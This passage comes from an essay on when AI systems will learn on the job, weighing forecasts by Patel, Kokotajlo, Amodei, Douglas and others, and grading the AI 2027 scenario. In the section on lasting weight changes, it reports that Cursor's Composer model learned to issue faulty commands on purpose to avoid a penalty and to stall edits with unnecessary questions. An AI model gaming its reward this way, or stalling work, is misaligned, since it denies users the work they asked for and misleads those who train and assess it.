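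Patel thought that was too early, because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task right, and because there are no recordings of computer use comparable to the text on the internet. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and noted that GPT-4 came four years later. That comparison alone would put the equivalent of GPT-4 for computer use in 2029, but he thought more computing power, more researchers and a better starting model might make up for the difficulties.

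A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel still described progress on computer use as slow. A thousand copies of an agent can practise on identical copies of a coding project, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that practised on its checkout page. He expected much faster progress once AI could build accurate copies of such sites. In early December 2026 the Anthropic researchers' date was a few weeks away and looked too early, though that is mostly Patel's judgment, not a test result. It was too soon to judge the 2028 date.

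### Whether notes can replace practice

Patel had tried giving AI models small jobs, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated their work five out of ten, which he found impressive, but it bothered him that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what worked and adjusting.

He explained the difference with a saxophone. A child learns to play by blowing into it, listening and trying again. In his analogy, each student instead gets only one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone either. Patel thought no set of instructions would ever be good enough, and that users who try to improve a model by rewriting its prompt are in the teacher's position. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published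 in August 2026, he maintained that the instructions would still fall short even if an endless line of students each added to them.

Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the result, its suggestions improved. It lost that understanding when the session ended. Compaction, which summarizes the session, saves only part of what the model has learned. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary had left out the reason for it.

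Patel did not think fine-tuning was a good substitute either. Reinforcement learning needs a practice environment and a way of scoring attempts, while his editors learned their jobs without anyone building these for each part of the work. A model might one day turn a user's general feedback into its own practice problems, but Patel thought this sounded very hard and might not work across different kinds of tasks.

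These are arguments that the problem is hard, and they do little to support a particular year. His main reason for the date was that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Four months later, in his interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel said he had no prior on whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. So 2032 should be read as a rough guess by someone who had thought carefully about the obstacle.

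Mowshowitz doubted the saxophone argument because a teacher of language models can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. The notes can run to millions of words and include programs that do part of the work. He suggested addressing the essay-writing problem by starting each session with a collection of Patel's earlier corrections, and the lost improvement by adding a code comment that explains why the improvement is there. He was inclined to bet that both of Patel's milestones would arrive on time.

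These remedies seem reasonable for preferences that someone can write down or show by example, but less convincing for skill. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, relevant written insights changed what agents tried but did not consistently improve their final results. The saxophone is an extreme case, though, since playing it is a physical skill and most office work is in words and numbers. Patel thought summaries would work better in programming than elsewhere, because so much of programming is text.

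### Lambert's systems problem

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in August 2025 in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought that achieving what Patel wanted was a systems problem, not a learning problem, and that nobody had yet given a model all the relevant information about a job in a form it could use. His posts there came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some models' context windows. If someone built a tool with every post labelled by topic and popularity with readers, he expected the model to make useful suggestions without any change to its weights.

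Lambert also rejected human learning as the standard for AI. He expected AI systems to learn continually in their own way, just as aircraft designers progressed from the Wright brothers' plane to the Boeing 737 without replicating a bird. He predicted that AI systems would manage a user's information better in 2026 and have in-context learning that "feels like rapid adaptation" in 2027.

The first part came true on a loose reading, because ChatGPT has a new memory feature and coding agents use memory files. The second part will be hard to score, because people will disagree about what feels like rapid adaptation. Lambert and Patel could both be right, since an assistant might seem to know its user very well in 2027 and still be a worse video editor in 2032 than a person with six months' experience.

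Much depends on how much information a job involves. A finished newsletter takes few tokens, but a video editor learns from watching footage, which Patel puts at about a million tokens an hour. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, so a video record of it would take about a billion tokens. The largest context windows held one to two million, so the record would be at least 500 times too long. Transcripts would take far fewer tokens, but they leave out what the video shows.

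One reader who replied to the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site had worked on long contexts for almost three years and wanted to treat an agent's whole working life as a single session. The reader listed three obstacles: context windows were far too short, long ones cost too much to use, and extra material helped very little after the first few examples. The reader thought better designs could overcome all three, but more or less agreed with Patel's dates.

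### Kokotajlo and the speed of research

Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, agreed with most of the essay, but in his reply to Patel he put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected a "superhuman coder" in early 2028, meaning AI that does a leading AI company's coding better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. He thought this was roughly as hard as Patel's tax milestone, which Patel also dated to 2028. AI would then speed up the search for better algorithms, and speed it up further once it had automated the rest of AI research. An advance that would intuitively come in 2032 would therefore arrive later in 2028. The AI 2027 scenario itself starts with a cruder method, frequent rounds of fine-tuning on new data.

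As a rough calculation, suppose the superhuman coder arrives at the end of March 2028 and continual learning would otherwise have come at the end of 2032. That leaves 57 months of research at the normal pace. Research would have to go a little more than six times as fast on average to finish in the nine months to the end of 2028. If it went twice as fast, continual learning would arrive in the summer of 2030.

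The two men could agree about the tax milestone and the difficulty of continual learning, and still differ by four years because they expected different things to happen in between. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected Kokotajlo's kind of argument. Human researchers had worked on the problem for most of a century, and Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers would solve it without a child's basic ability to learn.

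### Greenblatt's comparison with a human lifetime

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that his own median for "things going crazy" was also roughly 2032, but he disputed that reinforcement learning differs in kind from the way people learn at work. He said that people notice something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the result itself, and then adjust, and that a model could do the same.

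He thought models were worse at this in two ways. They judged their own work less reliably, especially once training rewarded them for a good verdict, and they learned less from each attempt (lower sample efficiency). Both weaknesses were matters of degree, and models were improving on both. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this into an easy product.

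Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ computing operations in a lifetime, and expected companies to soon train models with 10²⁷ operations, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a model could learn as much from each operation and each experience as the most capable people do, a training run of that size would produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. Even a run a tenth as large would equal more than 300 lifetimes.

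So human-like learning on the job is either much harder than it sounds or requires far more computation per lesson than a brain needs. Greenblatt expected companies to get around poor sample efficiency with large amounts of data and practice, and he thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. If he is right, Patel's milestone could come late in the sequence but soon after the step before it.

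He added that something other than learning often holds an AI back. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match programmers who had three hours for a task, and he thought this was usually because the agents were confused or bad at working independently. This makes the 2032 forecast harder to score, because a model that fails as a video editor may have failed to learn the job or may be unable to operate the editing software.

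### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years and later directed AI at Tesla, gave a longer estimate when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He said it would take about a decade before AI agents worked well enough to employ like interns. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

Karpathy's decade covers more than continual learning, because he also thought that agents lacked intelligence, could not use computers properly and did not handle images and sound well enough. Continual learning could therefore arrive some years before 2035 without contradicting him. He said he had watched people make predictions about AI for some 15 years, the problems looked difficult but solvable, and when he averaged it all out it felt like a decade.

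Like Patel, he thought models lacked a way to move experience from the context window into the weights. People seem to do something like this when they sleep, and he suggested that a model might review the day's work, write practice material from it and train a small set of extra weights for each user. The sleep framework of Behrouz and colleagues takes a similar approach, but so far only in small models.

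In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz replied that a decade seemed like an eternity for this. He mainly objected that Karpathy expected the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten, even though investment had grown enormously and AI was starting to speed up AI research. Karpathy had a reason to doubt the speed-up. He had just written a small, unusual program for training a chatbot, and coding agents had been little help because they kept trying to turn it into more ordinary code, whereas AI research needs a lot of code that nobody has written before. His experience was fair evidence about the models of 2025, but it became weaker evidence as coding agents improved.

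### Patel's view in December 2025 and June 2026

In his December essay, Patel wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, which means it would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. This range includes his earlier forecast of 2032. As evidence, he cited AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that much of this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job.

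One counterargument is that teaching a common skill once takes less work than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is particular to one employer. He described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that would be easy to train a model for. Patel replied that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training program for each small task, such as reading slides prepared one laboratory's way.

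Patel expected the problem to be solved gradually. In June he predicted that a "broken early version" would come well before anything that learned like a human. In December he said that a company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, and that its rivals would soon copy it. Douglas went further and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Whether an early version had appeared by December 2026 depends on what counts as one. Patel did not think that an AI could build up skills by writing notes to itself, so he would not count memory files. The model that suggests edits in the code editor Cursor came closer, because it was already updated from use. But Patel pointed out that it learned the same thing from everyone, which edits people accept, and needed more than 400 million requests a day to learn it. An AI working as a video editor would have to learn from one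 employer.

The same essay explains why this is difficult with some arithmetic. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

in the weights. When the model reads a token in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes, or some 35 million times as much. This fits with how much more readily a model uses what it has just read. It also shows why the context window can't simply keep growing for years.

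A possible remedy is on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model has a long session in its context window, and a second copy does not. The second copy attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights so that its probabilities for each next token come closer to those of the first. The method needs no score for the finished task and gives feedback on every token instead of once at the end. In June 2025 Patel had seen no obvious way to add continual learning to language models. A year later he could name several, and he described how an AI at the end of 2027 might work alongside someone for a week and then absorb what it had learned if that person gave it a thumbs up. He was sketching how things might go and gave no probability. An AI that learned this way could still learn a job more slowly than a person.

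### How much the wait so far can show

On 24 November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", so by his own judgment the milestone had not arrived. This is very weak evidence for his forecast of 2032 over Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028.

If the milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year from mid-2025, provided it hasn't already arrived, then a median at the end of 2032, 7.5 years away, gives a probability of arrival within t years of 1 − (1/2)^(t/7.5). With a median at the end of 2028, the probability is 1 − (1/2)^(t/3.5). The last column divides the probability of non-arrival under the later median by that under the earlier one, to show how strongly non-arrival would favor the later median.

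| By the end of | Arrived, if the median is 2032 | Arrived, if the median is 2028 | Absence favors 2032 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13% | 26% | 1.17 to 1 |
| 2027 | 21% | 39% | 1.30 to 1 |
| 2028 | 28% | 50% | 1.45 to 1 |
| 2030 | 40% | 66% | 1.79 to 1 |

If learning on the job hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the odds shift toward the later forecast by a factor of 0.87 / 0.74, or about 1.17. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then give the later one a 54% chance of being better. Arrival by then would be stronger evidence, favoring the earlier forecast by about 2 to 1.

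Neither forecaster assumed a constant yearly chance. Kokotajlo's argument puts most of the chance in 2028, after the superhuman coder. Patel found it hard to see how continual learning could come within a few years. For human-level AI in general, he expected the yearly chance to fall after 2030, because companies could not keep increasing their training computation more than fourfold a year. If both men had given the milestone a 5% chance by the end of 2026, its absence by then would favor neither forecast.

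### Patel's change of view in November 2026

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible as early as 2027. Such an AI could presumably learn a video editor's job, so the new forecast implies that AI will reach that milestone before 2032.

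Patel had called this route very implausible eleven months before. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours without the kind of learning on the job that he had thought so important. He argued that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because researchers can measure whether a change to a model helps and do not need a beautiful theory of why. He also cited METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. This supports Kokotajlo's mechanism, although a doubling is well short of the sixfold acceleration in the calculation above.

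The weakest part of the forecast is the step from faster research to an AI that can learn any job. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that much of the work is finding a measure that AI can improve without gaming it. Patel replied that several already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that better learning methods tend to spread, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread from translation to many other tasks.

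The video game is the closest of these to learning on the job, and testing it can take hours instead of months. But he had argued in his June essay that AI struggles to improve where feedback is slow and nobody can rerun the same situation thousands of times, as with six months in one job. Automated researchers could work on the game quickly, but the improvement might not carry over to the job.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepted that AI would be superhuman within a few years at some of the engineering that AI research needs. He thought this would make experiments much easier but would not make the models "dramatically different in nature". In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029.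 The researcher Ege Erdil gave this about a 20% chance, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

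## The prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas said that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He was one of the two Anthropic researchers who had told Patel to expect AI that could do taxes by the end of that year. A blog post, gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, traces the remark to the podcast No Priors. Both gu-log and Transformer leave out "probably" when they quote it, though that word is the only sign of how confident he was.

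According to gu-log, Douglas also said Anthropic's 2026 goal for business customers was a "virtual co-worker" that would join a company's Slack channels and meetings. This suggests the kind of product he had in mind, but an AI could do those things without getting better at its job over time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already played down the problem, saying that the company had "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was easier than it seems. Most people who repeat the line leave out the "maybe". Transformer dates the remark to August 2025, but the transcript from Singju Post (2025) shows that he made it in an interview on the Big Technology podcast, which premiered on 30 July. The mix-up may come from a separate interview in August, in which he suggested that a model might update its weights while it works.

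He argued by analogy with reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning and letting the model write down its working turned out to be enough. He expected greater scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because feedback on a job comes much more slowly than feedback on a mathematics problem.

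Amodei mentioned two routes to continual learning. One was a much longer context window. He saw no reason in principle why it could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That is about 130 million tokens, around a seventh of the billion that Patel's figures imply for six months of video. The other route was training with an inner and an outer loop, so that the model learns both within each task and across tasks. He added that AI would transform the economy even if nobody ever solved the problem, because ten million Nobel prize winners who could not absorb any new information would still make a lot of discoveries in biology.

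### What the wording leaves open

Nobody can score Douglas's prediction as it stands. It has a deadline, the end of 2026, but no test for what counts as "satisfying" and no named judge. Anthropic's engineers, its customers and a sceptic such as Patel would probably judge the same solution differently. It is also unclear whether the solution has to be on sale. If a method worked inside Anthropic in November 2026 and the company kept it secret, Douglas could reasonably say he had been right, but nobody outside the company could check.

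The probability is also unclear, because some people say "probably" when they mean 55% and others when they mean 90%. If the prediction failed, a 55% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A 90% forecast would be a serious mistake, with a score of 0.81.

Even a forecast about a speculative idea can be more precise. A forecaster who goes by Testingthewaters wrote that within six months, one line of research would produce a small language model about as good as GPT-4 that was "constantly learning and updating weights" and so had effectively no context limit. The forecast gave a deadline, a rough size and a level of ability, so *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, could mark it false.

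### Anthropic's later statements

In February 2026 Amodei gave a longer timeline than Douglas had. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job, and that there was a "good chance" of solving this within a year or two. Two years from then is early 2028, so a failure to solve it in 2026 would count against Douglas's prediction but not yet against Amodei's.

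Patel also asked Amodei how long it would be before Patel had no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to two years, or maybe one to three, and called this more of a "50/50 thing". He was 95% to 99% sure that it would happen within ten years. Patel's own forecast refers to the same test, so the two can be compared directly. Amodei's 50/50 date falls somewhere between early 2027 and early 2029, and Patel's is 2032.

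However, Amodei doubted that continual learning was necessary. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", since a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought broad training and in-context learning might be enough for AI to do most valuable work. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that month, he suggested that not letting AI systems learn continually might be one way to keep them safe. If Anthropic took that view, it might solve continual learning and choose not to release the solution.

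### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

Several other people argued in February 2026 that the problem was close to solved without changing the model's weights. Mowshowitz expected skill files and context to be "plenty good enough", and thought this would be clear within the year. His main reason was that companies release a better model every few months. Anyone who has trained a job's lessons into the old model's weights must then repeat the training or keep using the old model, whereas a new model can use the old one's notes immediately.

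Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind after using the coding agents of early 2026. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complicated project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. In one case it found that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step two months earlier, and it planned for that step in the new work. Ball thought a software engineer would pick up this sort of thing over weeks or months, and he struggled to see why it should not count as learning on the job.

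It is a good example of useful memory but weaker evidence that the agent improved, because the lesson was already in Ball's files and the agent only had to find it and see that it applied. The agent may have been just as good at this on its first day with his files.

The economist Samuel Hammond gave a more technical argument, under the slogan that in-context learning is "(almost) all you need". The numbers that a model stores as it reads change how it responds to later text, so it behaves as if its weights had changed. Hammond expected developers who wanted more than in-context learning to treat these numbers as a short-term memory and convert them into a small adjustment to the weights. The next session would then start with an empty context window and a slightly different model, which the developer could test against the old one. But he thought this might not gain them much while companies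 kept releasing better models. Leaving the weights unchanged would also avoid the privacy problems of storing a user's data in them.

How long an AI assistant can keep adding notes to its context window depends on how fast they accumulate. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong gave the example of a million-token window with half kept free for the current task. An assistant that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill the other half in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total and kept the details in files it could look up, the space would last 500 days. By then a newer model would have replaced it, perhaps with a longer window and better at selecting which notes to keep.

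This deals with storage, which may not be the hard part. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, treats a very long context and the ability to learn a new job as separate things, which seems right. An assistant could have a year of a firm's accounts and emails in its context window, recall any line of them, and still be no better at spotting a suspicious invoice in December than in January. Another objection on the forum was that experts rely on knowledge that has become part of how they think, not on good notes.

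Amodei and Patel had a similar argument about programming. Amodei said that Anthropic's engineers seldom complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company, and that some no longer wrote any code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have anything similar. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it meant a model could read in minutes what takes a new programmer six months to learn.

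Both points hold for programming. The two men disagree about how many other jobs there are where people have written down most of what matters, or could easily do so, and neither had figures for that. Patel gave one small piece of evidence from his own work. By February 2026 he had raised his rating of models at choosing clips from five out of ten to perhaps seven, but because companies had released better models, not because any model had learned the job.

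### One breakthrough away

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) called using a long context window in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion" that would not be practical over weeks or months. They thought a real solution might need lasting updates to the model's weights.

Their article builds on *A Definition of AGI*, the paper that gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory. Khoja was one of that paper's authors. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, and a well-educated adult would score about 100%. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. Khoja and Hiscott sorted the remaining gaps by how large an advance each would need:

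- Ordinary research and engineering would probably be enough for most of them, including vision, hearing and speed.
- A "standard breakthrough" is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. They thought continual learning needed one of these.
- A "paradigm shift" is as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers. They thought continual learning probably did not need one, though they called it the most uncertain gap of all.

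Only Khoja put dates on this. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Long-term memory is worth 10% of the score, so even a model that is perfect at everything else needs more than half marks for memory to pass 95%. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model would score more than half marks for memory by the end of 2028.

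Two months later he made that forecast directly. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 80% chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning by the end of 2028. They required a system that learns over weeks from its mistakes and from written feedback, and generally does not repeat those mistakes. They would count the forecast as correct if a system scored at least 8 out of 10 on the long-term memory part of *A Definition of AGI*.

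This question is much better than Douglas's because it specifies a test, a threshold, a date and a probability. A system might still score 8 by remembering what it was told, yet not fit the description because it keeps making the same mistakes.

It also allows a rough comparison with Douglas's prediction. If the chance is the same in each of the three years, an 80% chance by the end of 2028 means about a 42% chance by the end of 2026, or less if the work starts slowly. That is not quite "probably", even though Ren and Khoja are among the more optimistic forecasters. On the same assumption, if 2026 ended without the breakthrough, their chance for the end of 2028 would fall from 80% to about 66%.

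Researchers who specialise in continual learning set a higher standard. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting older memories. He thought Google's Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough. Karpathy thought continual learning was "three or four or five" major papers away. That many would be hard to fit into a single year unless they arrived almost together, even though the number sounds close to Khoja and Hiscott's one breakthrough.

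### What safety researchers expected

The 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, whose definition of continual learning was given earlier, also collected probability estimates. Its organisers published answers from nine people, including staff at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Every question was optional, so each result is based on even fewer people.

Seven people estimated the chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Six people estimated the chance that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner, where "transformative" meant able to do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that earns more than half of the world's wages. Four put it above 50%, including three who put it above 70%. The two results are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years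 away.

On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent expected continual learning to take 10 to 15 years. Another thought it might be much closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a great deal through common code and skill files. A third declined to predict because the definition was not rigorous enough.

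The organisers called it a fairly low-effort survey. The seven were not a random sample of safety researchers, and even if they had been, five out of seven would be consistent with anything from about 29% to 96% of the whole group. The survey is therefore poor evidence about when continual learning will arrive, though it is better evidence that there was no expert consensus for Douglas to agree or disagree with.

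### Three ways to settle it

Douglas's prediction didn't specify a test for "solved", so scoring it requires adding one. Three possible tests follow, starting with the easiest to meet. The third is split in two because the verdict depends heavily on whose experience the model learns from. The confidence figures are rough judgments of how likely each verdict is to be right.

| By the end of 2026 | Verdict in early December | Confidence |
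|---|---|---|
| An assistant on public sale usefully remembers facts and corrections from earlier sessions | Met | 95% |
| An AI system gets measurably better at one job over at least four weeks, with no change of model | Not met | 90% |
| A language model on public sale keeps updating its weights from the experience of all its users | Met | 85% |
| The same, but each customer's copy learns from that customer's work | Not met | 80% |

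**Useful memory.** ChatGPT's saved profile of the user and the memory files of coding agents both meet this standard, although they miss some facts. However, ChatGPT already had a memory 20 months before Douglas spoke. It improved a lot in 2026, but he is very unlikely to have been predicting something that people were already using.

**Improvement at a job.** A fair test would compare the model with a fresh copy of itself, as Continual Learning Bench does. Suppose an assistant handles 60% of an insurer's claims without correction in its first week and 75% in its fifth. If a fresh copy handles 70% of the fifth week's claims without correction, 10 points of the gain came from easier claims and 5 from experience. Companies often replace their models, and doing so partway through the test would spoil the comparison.

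Published tests of this kind last hours or days, not weeks, and show moderate gains that vary a lot with the task. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that a deployed system may accumulate logs and documents and still be "no better on day 500 than it was on day one". That is a newsletter's impression, not a measurement, but it fits Patel's experience. Nobody has shown such an improvement. It is less certain that no system could manage it, since a company may have measured one privately, or an agent with good notes might pass if someone ran the test.

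**Lasting changes to the weights.** This criterion would be far too easy without the words "language model", because social media recommendation systems have adapted to their users for years. The best example among language models is Composer, which powers the agent in the code editor Cursor. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights and tests the result before release. This cycle can produce a new version every five hours.

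The measured benefits are small. A summary on daily.dev reports that users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to issue faulty commands on purpose at times to avoid a penalty, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit it hasn't made.

Whether this is continual learning depends on whether the company's updates count as the model's own learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from the developer, and each update to Composer is technically a new version, though a largely automatic process produces it. More importantly, Composer learns from all its users at once, which was Patel's objection to Cursor's edit-suggesting model. The last verdict in the table is the least certain because a start-up such as Engram may already have a small product that trains a separate model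 for each customer.

Of these versions, improvement at a job seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by solving continual learning "in a satisfying way", and on that reading Douglas's prediction was on course to fail. If "probably" meant 70%, a failure would give him a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have received for a 50% forecast. One failed prediction at 70% is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill.

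Mowshowitz's version of the prediction was more accurate. Notes and context had become the standard way for AI products to remember things, as he expected. But he also expected it to be clear within the year that these methods were good enough, and in August Patel still disagreed.

The verdicts had little time left to change. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, so Douglas's own company was unlikely to produce a last-minute success. Before the end of the year, another company could still have released a model that learns from each customer, but a four-week test that began on 5 December would not finish until January.

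## The AI 2027 scenario and the grading of its pace

Kokotajlo's date for continual learning draws on *AI 2027*, a longer forecast that he and four co-authors wrote as a story. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and it describes AI development from then until late 2027, mostly at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company trains AI systems to speed up its own research. It has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and, by December, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

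Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, making each a plausible continuation of the last. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again.

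The title refers to the year the authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the project. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

So the authors expected AI to progress more slowly than in their scenario. In the scenario, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027, about 27 months after publication. If Kokotajlo's median was the middle of 2028, he expected this to take 39 months, which means progress at 69% of the scenario's speed. A grade of about 70% would therefore be close to what he predicted.

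### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo (2021) had used the same method four years earlier in *What 2026 looks like*, written more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He argued that most stories about the future start from an ending and work backwards, so he started from the present and wrote one year at a time, up to 2026.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions with him. Kokotajlo had expected language models to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and later to work in groups that checked each other's output. Both happened, and are known as "chain of thought" and "agent frameworks". He also predicted training runs that cost over $100 million and American limits on chip exports to China, although he expected the limits in 2024 and they came in 2022.

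His worst miss was probably his prediction that AI would flood politics with propaganda and drive liberals and conservatives to use separate technology. He also thought that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, and that companies would make agents by training language models to play games. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) is an outside grading of 35 predictions from the essay's first three years.

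| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In total, 19 of the 35 predictions were fully right. The share falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year builds on guesses about the year before. The grading is rough. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was not neutral.

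Even so, this is an impressive record for a forecast made in 2021. It is weaker evidence about the later forecast. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that the 2025 scenario has more technological transitions to get right. One of the transitions he listed was online learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as new data comes in.

### How the AI systems in the scenario learn

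The scenario has four stages of learning, and only the first was due by December 2026.

| Date in the scenario | What changes |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain frequently updates its models with more data or partial retraining |
| January 2027 | The weights change every day |
| March 2027 | Models get a richer long-term memory and a more efficient way to learn from solved tasks |
| September 2027 | The gap between human and AI learning efficiency shrinks rapidly |

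In January, a model called Agent-2 trains almost continuously on video games, coding problems and research tasks. Each day's version learns from data the previous day's version produced. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then work as researchers, and by March they have helped OpenBrain make two breakthroughs, which go into Agent-3.

The first breakthrough concerns memory. Older agents keep written notes. If a model chooses each token from about 100,000 possibilities, a written token carries about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). Internally, the model represents each step of its work as a list of several thousand numbers. Agent-3 can pass these lists directly to itself, and each could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token. Its long-term memory consists of similar lists. Some of these memories last for one task, while others serve all the agents that work for a particular person or company,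 or do a particular type of job.

The second is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain uses far more computation than usual on a problem, for example by running many copies of a model and keeping the best answer. It then trains a new model to reach that answer quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Early versions of this already worked in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work well enough for the method to work. This assumption matters a lot for learning on the job, where work is rarely scored automatically.

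Agent-4 arrives in September and still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain. AI 2027 forecast, as Greenblatt did, that AI would automate much of AI research before it learned as efficiently as people do.

Agent-2's daily updates are not quite continual learning in the sense Patel cares about. The model learns from OpenBrain's practice tasks, and OpenBrain doesn't release it, so no outside employer could train it by working with it. Agent-3's shared memory comes closer, because all the agents at one company could draw on what any of them had learned. But AI 2027 gives no test for how well this memory should work. It also allows that something else might happen instead and end up "functionally similar" for the story, which would make the forecast hard to mark wrong.

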